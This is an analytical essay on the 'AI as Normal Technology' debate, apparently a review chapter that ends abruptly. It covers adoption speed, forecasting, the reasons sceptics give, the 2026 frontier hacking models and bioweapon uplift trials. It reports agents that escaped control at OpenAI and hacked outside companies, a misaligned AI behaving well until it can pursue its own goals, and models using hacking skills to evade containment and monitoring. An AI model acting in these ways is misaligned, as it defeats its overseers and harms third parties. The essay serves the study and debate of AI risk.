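Narayanan and Kapoor separate three activities that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations use the products, which may require changes to habits, workplaces and laws. A sudden advance in methods has little effect until the two slower stages catch up.

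Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

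The outside world also limits how fast developers can build good products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round of driving had to be safe enough to permit the next. Reorganising around a new technology can also take decades. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines.

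One study the essay cites found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. Even if AI had done all the work in those hours instantly, output would have risen by less than 4%, because at most 3.5% of working time would have been freed. Larger gains require people to use AI for more of their work, however good it becomes.

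### Who has to adopt it

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals still have no good AI for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions arranging it. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures measure how many people use AI, not how many hours they use it, so the point about working time remains unanswered.

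Alexander's better argument is that an intelligence explosion requires quick adoption only by AI companies, which face little regulation. His scenario also depends on governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

Evidence from 2026 gives both sides some support. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts their view of the labour market because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Late in the year, world output was still growing at its old pace. But the *AI 2027* argument most needs fast adoption in AI research, and there Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that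 Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter within months.

The essay also described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest, a judgement that the surge in Anthropic's code output has since made out of date. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That claim is hard to maintain given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. They also argued that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence anyway, because an AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. That may be true of obstacles such as drug trials and factories, but it is less true of those in an AI company's own research.

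Alexander quantifies the race between capability and adoption in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and estimates how long after AGI various events would occur.

| Event after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
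| AI is clearly smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

By these medians, AI would surpass human geniuses about six years before ordinary AGI had taken over half of office work. But Alexander expects the point of no return to come after AI becomes superhuman. He thinks it probably requires either superhuman AI in wide use or a far stronger AI with some unknown amount of adoption. So he agrees with "AI as Normal Technology" that slow adoption could delay a takeover, but disagrees about how long the delay would be.

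### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion, because nobody can rank species or machines on a single scale of intelligence. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people.

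Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rising capability could give AI more power, and that enough power could lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on keeping AI from gaining power. They suggest audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the computer security rule that each system should have access only to what its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

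Alexander answers that size has no single scale either. Nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. He agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on a secure web connection against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to admitting a weakness in comparing AI with people who use AI. They say that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If that became true of running a company or inspecting another AI, supervisors would be approving decisions they could not check. Limits on the AI's power would then depend on whether the AI doing the checking was trustworthy. Ensuring that it was would require solving the alignment problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor hoped not to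 rely on.

### Forecasting and persuasion

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chess is unusual because speed of calculation decides the game. Many real tasks, it argues, have a large "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the world is partly random, and people already perform close to that limit. It therefore predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

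Alexander saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He wrote that the same reasoning, applied in 1980, would have set it at the skill of television pundits, whom later forecasters surpassed. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that the limit moves as data and training improve, and that both people and AI benefit from these improvements. They claim only that extra computation does not give AI the kind of decisive advantage it has in chess.

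So far the forecasting prediction has held, but narrowly. The best bots have only tied with professionals in Metaculus's comparisons, though they were far behind in spring 2025. If professionals are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should now level off beside them. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few rounds, the prediction will have failed, and much of the reason for expecting a ceiling in other kinds of judgement will be gone. Even a tie could matter a great deal in practice, because a company can run thousands of copies of a bot, far more than the number of top forecasters it could hire.

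Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to believe a claim, which required no sacrifice, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do gladly. Researchers can't ethically ask people to ruin themselves, so the prediction may stay untested in the cases that matter most for safety. Geoffrey Irving's list of the skills an AI would need to kill everyone includes persuasion, but an AI that could contact millions of people would only have to find some who were easy to persuade, which wouldn't require it to be better than the best human persuader.

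Narayanan would also significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum discussion. Software agents have moved in that direction. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, but they still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. Programming is easier for agents than errands such as booking flights, because an agent can run a program to see whether it works, while a wrong booking costs someone money.

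### The harms they expect

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about accidents, misuse and companies that neglect safety to compete. They worry most about people and organisations using AI for their own ends in ways that deepen inequality, concentrate power, enable mass surveillance or weaken the press and democracy. None of these harms requires superintelligence or a sudden jump in capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

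"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper's reason for doubt is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be trusted with anything more important. Such early trials would catch an AI that is clumsy or too literal, but a misaligned AI could pass them by behaving well until it had a chance to pursue its own goals. The paper treats this kind of deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the AI's internals and by using other AIs to detect it. Alexander replies that using other AIs fails if they are misaligned too. He also thinks uncertainty is a poor reason for giving a risk less weight, and recalls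 people in early 2020 who called a coronavirus pandemic too speculative to prepare for.

The events of summer 2026 count against another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Yet the agents that escaped control inside OpenAI hacked other companies before any customer had adopted them. A company's internal use could be called deployment, but it lacks most of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from slow adoption, such as wary buyers and regulators.

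### Resilience or restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Examples include helping hospitals and power grids find their own software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. The paper opposes non-proliferation, which means trying to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI through licences or bans on publicly released models. It argues that such limits cannot last, because the know-how is widespread and costs keep falling, and that they would leave a few companies with too much power.

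"AI as Normal Technology" calls restriction brittle, and an invented example shows why. Suppose an attack has to get past four independent checks, each of which stops half of all attempts. About 6% of attempts succeed. If AI makes one check useless, that rises to 12.5%. A single restriction on access to AI might stop 95% of attempts, which is slightly better than the four checks, but if someone leaks the model, every attempt succeeds. The four checks are more resilient only if they fail separately. An AI capable enough to defeat them all at once would remove that advantage, so whether resilience is enough depends partly on whether superintelligence is possible.

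In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well governments prepare. Slow adoption may protect jobs for decades but do almost nothing to delay a cyberattack. They also conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks, that temporary restrictions on the most advanced systems might help, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. They believe restrictions would gain only a few months, which would be useful only if governments used the time to prepare.

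Some critics accept Narayanan and Kapoor's policies but reject their reasons. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but it favours building up defences quickly because it considers AI abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor also share some views with their best-known opponents. In November 2025, they and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* issued a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). According to an AI-generated abstract of the statement, they agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that governments should prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own and stop companies from running an unmonitored self-improvement loop. This suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect slow adoption alone to contain a self-improving AI.

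### Newport on the pursuit of superintelligence

Cal Newport is more skeptical than Narayanan and Kapoor about what AI companies can achieve, and trusts the companies less. On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The next day, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence. He said that nobody knows how to build one, or even whether it is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He also dismissed the idea that models will solve the problem by improving themselves, calling it a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

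He still thinks that the pursuit of superintelligence is dangerous, because people who believe they are building the most important technology in history care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for OpenAI's hacking incident. As he tells it, the company took ordinary software agents, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them behind poor barriers, because it wanted to do well on a hacking test it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, not extinction. He wants outside intervention to change how these companies work, and he wants other AI research to continue.

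Newport's account of the incentives is plausible whether or not superintelligence is possible. His confidence that the damage will stay limited is less secure, because the same carelessness would do more harm with much more capable agents. He offers little evidence, beyond his judgement of language models, that agents will not improve that much. METR's later finding at Anthropic suggests that AI help with AI research is real, though it does not show that superintelligence is close.

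### What sceptics base their case on

Sceptics about existential risk therefore have different reasons. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to count these reasons in *Why They Disagree*. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its September 2026 revision. They took episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's interview podcast and had two language models separately break each guest's views on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model combined the results. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

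The podcast yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
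|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly want the same things. They disagree about how AI will develop and what it will do, and partly about definitions.

The most common reason for optimism, given by ten speakers in ten arguments, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six arguments held that AI lacks animals' evolved drives because people design it. Most conclusions rested on a single argument, so these two reasons account for roughly one in nine and one in fourteen of the optimistic cases. The rest were spread over dozens of other mechanisms. The most common reason concerns when superintelligence will arrive, not how fast the takeoff will be. Someone could expect superintelligence in fifty years and still expect a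 sudden takeoff.

For some sceptics, takeoff speed is central. Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers catastrophic risks manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. They found seven points of disagreement. Five were about, or followed from, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two were whether good AIs could make a disaster recoverable and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to irreversible disasters.

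One host chose all the guests, and the interviews run from 2018 to 2026, so some of the optimists were talking about much weaker systems. The counts are therefore a poor guide to what share of experts hold each view. They still suggest that proof of a fast takeoff would not change many sceptics' minds. It would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's either, because they would still ask how the AI would get its power.

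## Hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra

Slow adoption of AI does little to delay a cyberattack, so hacking is a good place to look for dangers that come before superintelligence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a general-purpose model and judged it too good at hacking to release in the usual way.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software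 that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help. In June it released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

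*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

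### Astra reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability threshold, and OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs by comparing the model's abilities with them. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Level | General definition | What it means for hacking | When OpenAI must have safeguards |
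|---|---|---|---|
| High | "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Before release |
| Critical | Capabilities with a real chance of creating "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | During development as well |

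A model could meet each of these definitions through hacking skill alone, without being superintelligent. Severe harm is also a much lower standard than what most researchers call catastrophe, since it starts at thousands of casualties rather than millions of deaths. The economic standard may be even easier to meet. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime might already cost the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 40%, the extra $200 billion would count as severe harm even if no one died, provided that losses from many separate crimes can be added together.

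OpenAI had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in hacking. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model named Astra. The company was already dealing with the July break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, which its own agents had carried out without Astra's involvement. After the break-in it paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. On 18 August it reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was also monitoring its models' reasoning and actions much more widely, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

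OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited number of organisations and promised wider access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

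The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls while it worked on the safeguards. Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply, because OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until September. Even a precisely defined threshold can leave several weeks in which a company suspects that a model has crossed it but has not yet said so.

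Astra's safeguards are better than its predecessor's but far from complete. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, a person who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. That figure isn't an estimate of how often misuse would succeed, because OpenAI has other defences, including systems that monitor for suspicious use across conversations. But the gaps in the model's refusals explain why the company also restricted access.

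### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview can help test whether dangerous abilities arrive in jumps. Anthropic had called the model a leap, but sceptics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and no disaster followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review, examined the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them, which means turning them into something an attacker can use. People often confuse the two abilities.

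Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of exploitation tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who saw little difference between the two models had used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and some had relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

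Seven months is very small compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' historical study, which counted only those of ten years or more, but it means more in a field that moves this quickly. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At those rates, capability would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in seven months. The conversion is rough because the institute and Epoch AI measured different things.

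The jump looks very different depending on the test. Most of the results below come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), and the last row comes from the AI Security Institute.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws exploited as intended, out of 898, with two hours for each | 157 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| Flaws in a browser component that led to full control of it, out of 41 | 21 | 0 (every other model in the same setup) |
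| Simulated theft from automated financial contracts | $35 million | about $20 million (next best model) |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 22 | 16 (Opus 4.6) |

In the browser test, a sudden jump in complete successes followed more gradual progress. The test's designers divided the work into 16 intermediate abilities. Every model could trigger the flaws, models from Opus 4.6 onwards could make some use of them, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the next layer of protection. Complete successes rose from 0 to 21, but anyone tracking the intermediate abilities would have noticed in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, that models were getting closer. The jump in the table is still more than a quirk of the scoring, because an attacker needs complete successes.

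The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That rise could reflect the partners' $100 million in credits, with which they would have found many more flaws using an older model too. A security company claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but noted that it hadn't found any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages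 were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

The straight line might be the wrong comparison. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 had already been a notable improvement. If the trend was bending upwards, that would explain some of the seven months. Five months after Mythos Preview, Astra got a perfect score on the browser test. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a newer version of the test, on which Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks more like accelerating progress than a single leap followed by a return to the old pace.

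### Whether hacking comes with general ability

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model also made a "striking leap" on many other tests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on an index of general AI ability, found that Anthropic had made at least half a year's usual progress in two months. If hacking ability comes with general ability, a company cannot build a model that programs very well but hacks poorly, and each improvement its customers pay for also brings the danger closer.

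The Chinese company Moonshot ran something close to an experiment on this question. In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026, for Reuters) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want a freely available model to extend the limits of hacking ability. Moonshot then tested how often different models could exploit recently discovered flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

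| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. That slightly understates its effect, because the released model failed on twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. Even so, most of the gain remained, which supports Anthropic's explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares had inferred from the persistence of drug recipes that it is hard to remove a skill from a model. Moonshot's experience suggests it is also hard to keep a model that programs well from learning to hack.

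Other explanations remain possible. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot removed the material from two later stages of training and that K3.1 Pro appears to share K3's base, so whatever the base model had learned about hacking was still there. K3.1 Pro also received far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This could have taught it to persist through long tasks of any kind and so make better use of what it already knew. The filter may also have missed relevant material, since learning to repair a flaw partly teaches a model how to exploit it. And the test gave models the source code and a hint, which favours a good general programmer more than a real attack would. A stronger experiment would filter the data from the start of training and test the model on targets it knew nothing about.

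Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that in July it scored close to leading Western models on popular general tests but lagged far behind them in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, might explain the gap. That would make sense if the other model refused to help with hacking, leaving K3 no answers to learn from. But K3 was also behind in mathematics, so the popular tests may have overrated it.

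The two abilities therefore rise together, but at different rates. Developers can delay a dangerous skill relative to others, but Moonshot's model gained nearly 48 percentage points in three months even after Moonshot had tried to hold that skill back. A separate threshold for hacking still makes sense as a measurement, but a plan to build ever more capable models that never cross it looks weak.

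### More attacks, few new ones

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

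Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. People suspect AI in many of these cases, but the total doesn't show how many involved it, and each report counts equally, whether the breach exposed a customer list or shut down a hospital.

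Mythos Preview existed in April, and the rise that Britain's agency described began about five months later, with cheap models playing a large part. Harm so far seems to depend more on who can get a good enough model than on how capable the best one is. This fits the Sienickis' list of ingredients for misuse, which includes access and weak safeguards alongside capability. The finding that ordinary precautions still work also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience. But the attacks of autumn 2026 provide little evidence of what criminals could do with a Critical-level model, because the attackers mostly used weaker ones.

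Access to models that can hack this well may not stay restricted for much longer. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. In June, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read it as an admission that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If so, open models trail closed ones by months, and a company that withholds its best model gains about that much time.

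### What defenders do with the time

Defenders can use the same model to find flaws and repair them. Software makers also have the source code and can search it before the product is released. By July, Anthropic claimed that its project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June alone, over three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. OpenAI runs a similar programme, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for giving trusted defenders strong models before attackers use such models on a large scale.

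Defenders get most of the benefit of repairing flaws when few are left. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that hasn't been repaired. If the defenders repair 80, the attacker still has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If they repair 99, the chance drops to 10%. But repaired flaws stay repaired, and an attack on a well-protected system usually needs several flaws at once.

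A repair also helps only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital installs updates after 20 days, while attackers need 30 days to turn a published repair into a working attack. The hospital is safe from that flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days, and the same happens with each new flaw. This matters because Mythos Preview clearly improved at exploiting flaws, which hurts anyone slow to update, while its improvement at finding them, which helps software makers most, was uncertain. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such abilities would force organisations to install repairs much faster.

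Shared access thus seems likely to favour attackers at first and could favour defenders later, once they have cleaned up old software and check new software before it ships. Large technology companies will reach that point sooner than a water utility with 20-year-old control computers and no security staff. Moonshot argues that open models help with this kind of neglected software. They may help the utility, but only if someone there has time to run one.

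### From a break-in to mass deaths

Nothing that the British and Japanese agencies reported comes close to a catastrophe. For a cyberattack to kill millions of people, several things would have to happen together:

1. Somebody would have to want mass deaths, or be willing to risk them. Most criminals want money, and governments fear retaliation.
2. The attacker would have to reach the systems that run physical equipment, and not only office computers.
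3. The attack would have to disable many sites at about the same time.
4. Manual controls and physical safety devices would have to fail as well.
5. The damage would have to last long enough for people to go without water, food, heat or medical care, despite attempts at repair and rescue.

AI helps most with reaching equipment and with attacking many sites at once. Mythos Preview at first failed the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial site, getting stuck on the ordinary computers, but the later version completed it in three of ten attempts. Copies of a model can work in parallel, so at a 30% success rate, an attacker who tried 200 similar sites would expect to get into about 60. An attacker who needed 20 particular sites would almost never get them all. These figures assume undefended networks and independent attempts, but an alarm raised at the first site could protect the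 rest.

AI helps much less with the other conditions. It doesn't give people a motive, although an AI acting on its own goals would not need a human motive. It also doesn't stop engineers from opening a valve by hand. Electricity companies restore power after storms that damage far more equipment than any computer intrusion has, and each day of recovery reduces the number of deaths. An attack that led one nuclear power to believe another was attacking it would require fewer of these conditions, and OpenAI includes military systems among the targets that make its Critical level dangerous.

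Hacking could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. According to OpenAI's framework, a model able to act alone for long periods could use these skills to get around the barriers and monitoring that contain it, which would undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Even if the hacking itself killed no one, it would remove the safeguards against whatever the model did next. A model might be able to do this while still well short of superintelligence.

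OpenAI seems to worry more about biology than hacking as a direct cause of large numbers of deaths. Its description of the Critical biological threshold mentions millions of deaths, while the one for hacking gives no figure. People can restore a hacked computer from a backup, and a computer virus does not spread disease from person to person.

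## Help with biological weapons

People who think AI could cause mass death without superintelligence most often point to biology, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker stops work, whereas a hacker has to break into each new target. If each infected person infects two others within five days, ten cases become about ten million in a hundred days. A few people could therefore cause mass death with a single successful attack.

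### How the stages multiply

An attack requires intent to cause mass harm, the knowledge to plan the attack, the laboratory skill to produce a working agent and a way to release it. An attempt must succeed at every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The figures below are invented.

| | Knowledge | Laboratory skill | Release | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
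|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 2% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| AI helps with knowledge | 80% | 2% | 10% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| AI makes knowledge certain | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| AI helps with knowledge and laboratory work | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.8% | 7.7% |

Help with knowledge alone makes success four times as likely, and even perfect knowledge could only make it five times as likely, because 98% of attempts would still fail in the laboratory. Raising laboratory skill from 2% to 10% multiplies the risk by another five. An AI that knows a great deal of biology may therefore add little danger if it can't help people get past the hardest remaining stage. In the table, the number of attempts represents intent. If easier access led twice as many people to try, the chance of at least one success in the bottom row would rise to about 15%.

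### Trials of written plans

To measure uplift, researchers randomly give some people an AI and internet access, give others only the internet, and compare the results. The first trials judged people's written work rather than their ability to make a weapon. In early 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams playing attackers wrote plans that were no more viable with language models than without them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials used models that are now long out of date.

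Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had a different result. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63% and the control group 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. The groups were small, so the margin of error was wide, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

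Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these aim to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop biological weapons, though it had not concluded at the time of the release that Opus 4 was dangerous.

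### Novices in a laboratory

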